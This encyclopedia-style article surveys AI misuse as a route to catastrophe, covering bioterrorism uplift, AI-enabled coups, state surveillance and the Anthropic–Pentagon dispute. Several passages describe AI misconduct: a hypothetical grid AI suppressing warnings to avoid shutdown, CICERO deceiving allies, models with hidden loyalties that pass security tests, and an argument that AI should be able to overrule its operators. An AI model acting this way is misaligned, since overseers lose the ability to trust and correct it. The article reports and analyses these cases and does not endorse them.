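# Misuse of AI as a source of civilization-scale catastrophe

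## What counts as misuse, as an accident and as a catastrophe

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, or to gain something through harm to others. Familiar cases are scams, blackmail and faked intimate images. People might also use capable AI systems to make biological weapons, disable infrastructure, deceive a whole population or seize power, and so cause a society-wide catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how likely that is and how it compares with the danger of accidents, in which an AI system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended.

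The worry grew with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of users at almost a billion in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. They also point out that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same, a property usually called dual use. For example, a system that writes working software can also help to write malicious software. In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England issued a declaration that listed misuse among the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

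People who write about AI risk agree more on the concern than on the terms for it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks compiled from existing lists, found that writers use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

### One blackout, four explanations

Suppose that the power fails across a large region for several days, and that AI had a part in it.

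A hostile group might direct an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, to break into a power company's network and shut down the grid. This would be misuse because the group wanted the blackout and used AI to cause it.

Suppose instead that the power company runs an AI system to balance supply and demand. A heatwave produces readings unlike any in its training data, the system miscalculates the load, and one line after another cuts out. This is an accident because nobody wanted it to happen.

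In a stranger version, the balancing system has learned to keep its own performance score high, an aim the engineers never meant to give it. It suppresses the warnings that would have led them to take it offline, and a fault they could have repaired spreads across the grid. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not want it to have. The harm still counts as an accident because no human intended it, even though the system was pursuing an aim.

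Finally, structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and competition, with no single culprit or faulty system. For example, a dozen power companies that compete on price might each hand more of their control rooms to AI and dismiss the engineers who could run the grid by hand, since a company that kept them would have to charge more and would lose customers. Every AI system could work as specified, but all of them could respond to a small disturbance in the same way, with nobody left who can step in.

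All four versions end in a blackout, but the remedies differ. Identity checks on users might have stopped the hostile group but would not have helped in the heatwave. Some writers think the distinction between misuse and accident is misleading because real disasters mix the two. Still, the definitions settle some cases that seem hard to classify. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, a developer used GPT-4 a month after its release to run an agent called ChaosGPT, with the stated aim of "destroying humanity". The agent gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further. This counts as misuse because the agent was doing what its user had told it to do, even though an AI system with such an aim sounds misaligned. CAIS also classes it as misuse.

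Deception involving AI can be misuse or an accident, depending on whose aim the falsehood serves. People who use AI to flood a country with invented news stories are misusing it, whereas an AI system misleading the person it works for is an accident. CAIS gives the example of CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Meta trained the system to be honest, but it still made false promises to its allies and turned on them. Slattery and colleagues describe a simpler failure, in which a language model states falsehoods without any intent to deceive, because its training data were noisy or out of date. A chatbot that tricks customers into giving up private data also deceives its users, but the case is misuse if the company instructed it to do so.

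### What AI can add to a harmful project

People planned massacres, frauds and coups long before they had computers. AI could contribute at least five things to such plans: knowledge, skill, labour, speed and obedience.

Knowledge is the most discussed. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Skill is harder to supply, because much of what a laboratory worker or engineer can do is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A beginner may read a perfect explanation and still fail in the laboratory. The gap between knowing and doing is narrower in software, because the AI system can do the work itself. Slattery and colleagues report an expectation that people with little technical experience could produce malicious code with its help.

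Saving labour matters most where a project once needed a large staff. The standard example is mass surveillance. A secret police force used to need many people to collect, read and compare records, and machine-learning tools now link large datasets for far less money. Slattery and colleagues and CAIS both cite a 2022 episode as evidence of speed, in which researchers at a small pharmaceutical company used a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates in under six hours. These were only computer designs, and anyone who wanted the substances would still have needed the chemistry, so the episode is poor evidence that AI reduces the skill required.

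Obedience in AI systems deserves more attention, because a system that carries out every order replaces human accomplices who could refuse, stall or inform the police. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba, under attack from American depth charges, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. CAIS tells the story as a warning about powerful technologies, but it also shows how much can depend on one person's refusal. CAIS also says that autonomous weapons let leaders attack without risking their own soldiers' lives, which reduces political resistance at home.

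For all five, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other tools they already have, such as a search engine. Instructions available in any library give little uplift, even if they look alarming.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Legislators and researchers set very different thresholds for a catastrophe. The table below applies four of them to three invented events: a blackout that kills 300 people and costs 40 billion dollars, the same blackout costing 150 billion dollars, and a pandemic that kills 20 million people.

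| Threshold | Blackout, $40 billion | Blackout, $150 billion | Pandemic, 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (some laws on frontier AI) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 1 million deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Fails | Passes, on cost alone | Passes |
| Death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Human extinction | Fails | Fails | Fails |

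The frontier AI laws set their threshold at either 50 deaths or serious injuries, or one billion dollars in damage, which works out to 20 million dollars per casualty. The next level requires either a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, which works out to 100,000 dollars per death. Between the two levels, the casualty threshold rises 20,000-fold and the damage threshold only a hundredfold. An expensive cyberattack that kills hardly anyone can therefore reach the higher level, while an epidemic that kills half a million people reaches it only through its economic cost.

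A group that used AI to take over a government without much bloodshed might not reach any of the four thresholds, which measure deaths and dollar losses. If its rule became worldwide and permanent, though, many writers would call it an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Scattered harms are also hard to classify, because a billion dollars lost through 100,000 separate scams is a large sum but not a single event. Two experts' probabilities of a "catastrophe" are hard to compare without knowing which row of the table each had in mind.

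### Four classifications and the pathways they name

Researchers have sorted these dangers in several ways, and the boundary of misuse moves from one scheme to the next.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use "loosely" as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They divided it into threats to digital, physical and political security. Digital threats include criminals training machines to hack or trick their victims, physical threats include armed consumer drones, and political threats are those to public life.

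Five years later Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of CAIS widened the scope to catastrophic AI risks of every origin and sorted them into four groups: malicious use, an "AI race" between companies or states, organisational risks, and "rogue AIs". These correspond fairly well to misuse, structural risk, accidents and misalignment. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) kept the scheme and defined malicious use as cases where individuals or groups "intentionally use AIs to cause harm". The scheme places some cases oddly. CAIS discusses cyberattacks on power grids under the AI race, as part of military competition, so the hostile group in the blackout example would belong there. The theft of an AI system by criminals comes under organisational risks, because the organisation failed to guard it.

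Slattery and colleagues compiled AI risks from existing lists, which they found through a systematic literature search and expert recommendations. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains, including "Malicious actors & misuse", and 24 subdomains. Their first release, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

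Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, which matches the broad sense of "accident". Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the two they examine are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. This category overlaps only partly with structural risk, since racing between developers has no section of its own among the risks. Bengio and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A Chinese framework of 2025, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, instead lists loss of control and accidents as separate types.

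The next table shows where each scheme puts the main pathways of misuse. The percentages give the share of documents in the database that mention each one.

| Pathway | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | CAIS | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No heading of its own | Malicious use | 60%, in one subdomain with cyberattacks and other weapons | Malicious use |
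| Cyberattacks | Digital security | AI race | The same 60% | Malicious use |
| Disinformation and mass influence | Political security | Malicious use | 51%, together with surveillance | Malicious use |
| Concentration of power | No heading of its own | Malicious use | 41%, outside the misuse domain | No heading of its own |
| Fraud and scams | Digital security, as tricks on victims | No heading of its own | 37% | Malicious use |

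Cyberattacks and weapons are the misuse that authors cite most, followed by disinformation and surveillance. Slattery and colleagues put malicious software, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens into a single subdomain, so the 60 per cent figure does not show which of these the authors meant. How a source classifies the concentration of power matters more for comparing misuse with accidents. CAIS counts a government that uses AI to crush dissent as a malicious user. Slattery and colleagues classify the concentration of power as a socioeconomic harm, alongside inequality and job losses, although they count state surveillance and propaganda as misuse. A total for "misuse" based on their domains therefore leaves out part of what a tyrant could do.

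### How the literature divides by intent

Slattery and colleagues also coded the risks by cause. In the latest version, which the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026, 1,480 of the 1,725 risks had enough detail to code. The coders judged 35 per cent of these intentional and 35 per cent unintentional. For the other 30 per cent, the source documents left intent unclear or allowed for both. MIT Sloan reported similar shares for an earlier version, with 35 per cent intentional and 37 per cent unintentional.

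The intentional category is broader than misuse, so this result does not show a tie between misuse and accidents. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and the goal may belong to an AI system. The risk from a misaligned system that resists shutdown on purpose can therefore count as intentional, although it is an accident in the sense used above. In a finer breakdown by Slattery and colleagues, risks that humans cause intentionally make up about 23 per cent of the total, and those that AI systems cause intentionally about 8 per cent. The 23 per cent figure is the closer measure of misuse, though still a loose one.

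These shares do not measure danger either, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Fraud split into ten varieties adds ten times as many entries to the database as a single mention of an engineered pandemic. In addition, a single reviewer coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

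## The view that AI will let small groups kill on a mass scale

Some writers think an engineered pandemic is a more serious risk than most of the other entries in a database of AI risks. They argue that mass killing has been rare partly because the few people who want it seldom know how to do it, and that AI could give almost anyone a specialist's skills. They worry most about biology because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack is over.

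### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

The general argument predates today's chatbots. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

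Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked his colleagues to stop publishing, but explaining why would have spread the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

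This view requires only a few people who want to kill on a mass scale. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act to destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred. At present they lack the means. If a technology were so destructive and so easy to use that they would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it, Bostrom would call this a Type-1 vulnerability. He leaves open whether there is any technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none.

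The thought experiment is a good argument that humanity is safer because uranium happens to be hard to enrich. It does not show that AI is a black ball. That would require an argument that AI could make another destructive technology easy to use.

### How AI enters the argument

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to cause one, and that AI assistants could raise that number by orders of magnitude.

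In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes who those people would be. For the sake of argument, he assumes that developers have solved misalignment, so that AI systems do what people ask, and that anyone can rent one. He argues that someone able to release a plague today is probably a disciplined specialist with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has neither the training nor the patience to get it. He writes that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive", because it will give the loner the specialist's ability.

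The argument has five steps:

1. Few people want to cause mass death.
2. Few people have the skill to cause it.
3. The two groups barely overlap.
4. Capable AI supplies the skill to people who lack it.
5. The overlap therefore grows, even if nobody becomes more malicious.

Estimates of how many people want mass death are guesses. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that the world has more than 1,000 "zealots", who seek mass death and cannot be deterred. That is about one person in eight million, compared with Bostrom's figure of one in a million. In its introduction to a podcast interview with Esvelt, 80,000 Hours said that people and groups who want to destroy all human life are more common than listeners might think.

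The claim that few people have both the skill and the motive for such attacks has better support. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) points out, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which might seem to contradict the claim, but Amodei replies that this is a selection effect. If only skilled people can carry out a difficult attack, the successful attackers will be skilled, even if very few skilled people are malicious.

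The most contested step is the claim that AI can supply the skill. Anyone can already read published biology, so Amodei means something closer to technical support, with a model guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping when something goes wrong. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How much this matters depends on the starting likelihood, since three times a negligible chance may still be negligible. Laboratory trials with volunteers test the claim more directly.

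Skilled people may also lack necessary knowledge. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that nobody yet knew of a credible virus likely to start a new pandemic. He feared that well-meaning researchers would supply that knowledge by publishing their findings.

Amodei ranks biology as a greater danger than cyberattacks because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* (2026), Amodei's later essay of September 2026 stressed misaligned agents that hack.

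### The arithmetic of access, intent and success

A simple multiplication shows why holders of this view care so much about the number of people with access:

expected successful attacks a year = people with access × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The first row describes a world in which only trained experts could make an attempt, and the second row describes one in which AI gives 100 million users the same ability. Each later row changes one number from the second row.

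| Case | People with access | Share who try each year | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.003 | 1% | One in 33,000 years |
| AI users | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1% | One in 10 years |
| Fewer users | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1% | One in 100 years |
| More willing users | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1% | One a year |
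| Less willing users | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 1% | One in 1,000 years |
| Less capable users | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.01% | One in 1,000 years |

Because the three factors multiply, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. Only access differs between the first two rows, so it accounts for the 3,300-fold increase. The argument therefore doesn't require amateurs with AI to become as good as experts. Even if their chance of success were about three in a million instead of 1 per cent, they would add as much danger as the experts already pose.

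The number of experts matters less, and the estimates of it are rough. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt (2021) started with two million doctorates, guessed that one in twenty holders had relevant training and that one in twenty of those were skilled enough, and arrived at 5,000. A year later he started instead from the number of American virology doctorates and estimated that "perhaps 30,000" people could follow known methods for assembling a virus. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats this figure for people able to "create new pathogens", which sounds like a much harder task.

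The share of people who would try is the weakest number in the calculation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti assumes that, with AI help, about two in 100 million people without a scientific degree would try in a given year. At that rate, the second row of the table gives one success every 50 years. Bostrom's rate of one in a million gives one every year, but he was counting people with the motive, most of whom might never act on it.

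### Where the multiplication misleads

The formula treats willingness and competence as independent, but they are not. If willing people are likely to be impulsive and give up after a week, the 1 per cent chance of success is too high for them. Competence may also affect willingness, since people seldom attempt what they believe is impossible. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets the yearly rate of attempts among biologists with laboratory doctorates at thirty times the rate among people without a scientific degree. He doubles the rate for less trained people once AI can help them.

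He built these judgements into a model of lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. In the scenario with AI help, an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates can make a virus in a laboratory, and AI also produces attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. One would expect this smaller increase if most of the newcomers are less inclined to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

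The ranges around these figures are very wide. With AI help, Righetti's 90 per cent interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates went from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Their broad agreement with him is some reassurance about his judgement, but they too were estimating the frequency of an event with almost no record.

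Detection can also lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, because an attempt that takes months gives neighbours, suppliers and the police time to notice and stop it. Bostrom notes that how much this helps depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether anyone can tell them apart from lawful work.

The share of people willing to try also changes over time. Bostrom expects more people to consider a method after its first use makes it famous. Amodei observes that murderers copy one another. He notes that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s, with no technological change to explain the shift. A cluster of attempts could therefore follow years without any.

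### Why one success could outweigh many failures

If 99 of a hundred attempts killed nobody and one killed a million people, the average would be 10,000 deaths per attempt, but an observer who had seen only the failures would estimate it at zero.

Bostrom compares two imaginary teams, each of five semi-skilled people working for a year. One builds a single small nuclear device. If others could do the same, most cities would probably survive. The other makes a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single place. The tasks are equally hard, but only one team anywhere has to succeed at the second to cause a catastrophe, and he thinks civilisation would probably be devastated within a few years. By this he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

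He also concludes that reducing the number of willing people would help surprisingly little. Halving that number halves the expected attacks in the formula above, but he estimates that it lowers the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. Given that it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely. If one attacker can kill everyone, 4,000 willing people are as dangerous as 8,000. Halving their number prevents devastation only in the narrow range of cases where it would take more than half of them to cause it.

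Esvelt reaches a similar position, though he describes such a catastrophe as not "especially likely". He says that society cannot tolerate even a tiny chance of it, just as it cannot tolerate a tiny chance of a large nuclear war. But by this reasoning, almost any imagined disaster looks urgent if its death toll is large enough. The argument also needs an estimate of the probability, which Righetti tries to provide.

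The accuracy of that estimate matters because the remedies could be drastic. Bostrom argues that general protection against a Type-1 vulnerability would require states to monitor their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

### What would count as evidence against it

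Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at a chosen victim. Most disturbed individuals might also be unable to sustain the months of careful work required. He accepts that this may turn out to be true but calls it "very flimsy protection", because motives change, some ideological terrorists are patient, and a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

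That reply makes the view hard to refute by waiting. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, so a few years without one would be consistent with his view. Even a decade without one would be weak evidence, because if one success is expected in ten years, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. Failed attempts are more informative. The same invented numbers imply ten attempts a year, and at that rate the chance of a year with none is less than one in 20,000. If AI gave millions of people the necessary skill and the police still found hardly anyone trying, the assumed willingness would have to be much lower. This inference depends on the police being able to find failed attempts.

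Tests of AI models could also count against the view, and Amodei writes that an honest search must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". He argues that stricter laws would need stronger evidence than existed in January 2026. His company, Anthropic, uses a lower standard of proof for its own safeguards. It introduced extra protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons.

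Righetti offers a more definite test. His higher estimate applies only if a randomised controlled trial shows that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of the specified difficulty.

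## The view that governments and companies are the most dangerous misusers

Some writers think the most dangerous potential misusers of AI are the institutions that build it or command armies. AI might give a lone attacker the skill they lack, but heads of government, generals and the executives of AI companies already have skilled staff, money and legal authority. To seize total power, these leaders would also need many people to obey them, and the writers think AI could remove that need.

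### Why a seizure of power has needed cooperation

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers went on a general strike. He gave up within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

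Both groups of plotters had troops in the capital but failed because other people would not do the work. Anyone a plotter tries to recruit might also report him. An AI system that obeyed every order would remove both obstacles. It would also remove vetoes such as Arkhipov's aboard the Soviet submarine.

Human refusal has been an unreliable check, though. Twentieth-century governments found enough willing people to carry out genocides, and many coups have succeeded. Obedient AI would therefore make the most difference where a would-be dictator could expect soldiers and officials to resist, mainly in established democracies.

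### How AI could replace the accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They are considering future systems that are more capable than people at most kinds of work.

One way is to build systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. A president or general replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally, and can defend each replacement as a way to save money. An order that once passed through thousands of people then goes to many copies of the same model. Some human soldiers may refuse an order because they differ in courage and conscience, but copies of a model are likely to respond alike. A single decision about whom the model obeys could therefore determine how a whole force acts.

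An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model that serves customers normally but acts for him at a chosen moment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Not every robot would need the hidden loyalty, because small forces have taken capitals before when the rest of the army stayed in barracks. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

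The last way is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few officials or executives might have sole use of systems that are better than humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could gain power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup. Their advantage would grow if AI took over AI research and turned a short lead into a long one. Keeping a dangerous model from the public, a common safety measure, can create this exclusive access.

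Of the three, secret loyalty has the least public evidence, but researchers have tested a related possibility. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. The experiment shows that developers can plant a hidden aim and that auditors with good access can sometimes find it. However, the aim was not loyalty to a person, and the teams knew there was something to look for.

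A seizure of power that began as misuse might not stay under human control. Replying to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make a takeover by misaligned systems much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to use force and could not easily use other people to supervise it. But if humans kept control of a coup, that would be some evidence that the systems did what their users told them.

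### When obedience itself is the danger

Many safety researchers hope to build systems that always try to do what their operators want. In *Symbiosis, Not Alignment, as the Goal for Liberal Democracies in the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that this would be dangerous even if it worked, because such systems would concentrate enormous power in their operators. He thinks someone would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, and the result could be human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

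Friederich's argument relies heavily on the words "with time". If the chance of catastrophic abuse were, for illustration, 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would be 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. But if better institutions halved the yearly chance every decade, the cumulative chance would never rise above about 18 per cent. Friederich's conclusion therefore depends on the danger persisting from one generation of operators to the next.

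He suggests that democracies should treat advanced AI as a multigenerational project and aim for systems that live in symbiosis with people rather than simply obey an operator. A system that can overrule its operators would be a check on tyrants, but it also resembles the misaligned AI that other researchers fear. Whether one accepts his proposal depends largely on whether one distrusts rulers or AI systems more.

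The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how advanced technology could cause suffering, considers a wider range of outcomes. Its *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* divides them into war, totalitarianism and decay. In the war scenarios, AI speeds up weapons development and leaves leaders less time to decide. The totalitarian scenarios begin with a state, a company or a gradual expansion of control in response to other AI risks. Decay means society becomes permanently fragile, for instance because small groups can buy cheap, devastating weapons.

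War is perhaps the most worrying of these, for two reasons. New technologies have often proved destructive in wars, so this route to catastrophe has precedent. Some of the relevant weapons also look feasible soon, especially biological and cyber weapons, which may be cheap to develop and hard to regulate. The precedent is a good reason to take the threat from states seriously, since the world wars killed tens of millions of people. The feasibility of these weapons is a weaker reason, because it applies equally to small groups. But states can also use such weapons on a large scale, and some have nuclear arsenals in reserve.

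AI could also give great powers a motive to fight. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack while it still had a chance of winning. Automated command could make a crisis escalate faster than leaders could follow, although the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks automation might also make some decisions more precise and considered. An escalation that nobody wanted would be an accident or a structural risk. The Center counts reckless deployment as misuse, along with deliberate harm, so its ranking of war covers more than deliberate attacks.

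### Surveillance and censorship today

Some governments already use AI to watch people. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose model they used. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found and disrupted between January and July 2026.

In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks, recording calls and text messages. It can also recognise speakers by voice after they change SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the operator had this requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any chosen phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not shut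 down the platform because it runs on local computers with local AI models.

According to Anthropic, a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. In Iran, two linked security units used 16 accounts. One of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, and it used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

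When an operation trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria asked for help with covert interrogation, Claude refused. It also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China, but the user, whom Anthropic describes as a police academy student, tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Claude rejected the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software.

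In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so this surveillance did not require exclusive access to the best AI. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose the cases for their novelty, attributed some of them with only low or medium confidence, and cannot see what governments do with other companies' models or their own.

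States also decide what AI systems may tell people. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can stop it from discussing history and politics equally well. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The country's internet regulator reportedly tells companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square.

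Censorship can spread to AI models without a government ordering it. Ball and Hackemann cite findings that Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the available training text reflects decades of state control. They describe government attempts to shape models in Vietnam, Russia and Iran, among other countries, as well as political pressure on companies in the United States.

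Companies can do the same for their owners. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, and Ball and Hackemann report that its tone soon shifted. They also attribute Grok's claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to deliberate realignment, whereas xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system's instructions. On either account, a few people could change what a widely used model told the public with little cooperation from others, although this is a much smaller power than commanding a secretly loyal army.

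### Autonomous weapons

A coup needs force as well as information, and the machines that could supply force are less advanced than those that process information. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating that way. In Ukraine, both sides have fitted drones with software that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. People still plan and launch these missions, and the weapons take over for the last part.

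Large armed forces also use general-purpose AI. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes an "AI-first" approach in American operations from Iran to Venezuela. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the military as saying that humans make the final decisions. Outsiders have little way to verify how carefully an officer reviews a machine's recommendation, and hurried approval would weaken this safeguard even with a person formally in charge.

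The need to build and maintain hardware may slow any change. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers autonomous drones less urgent than biological design tools or cyber operations, because drones have to be manufactured in quantity. A government could copy an AI analyst overnight, but an army of machines would require factories, fuel and maintenance crews who could refuse to do the work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

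In 2026 American courts took up the question of who may refuse a military order. The Department of Defense had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable.

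In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court record, reports that Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to accept and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk.

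The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, quoted by Fox News, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that the government planned either. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could set limits beyond those in the law.

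Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and again in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of reasons "slim". She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. In Washington, the federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

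The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought a company that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply-chain risk as the law defines it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

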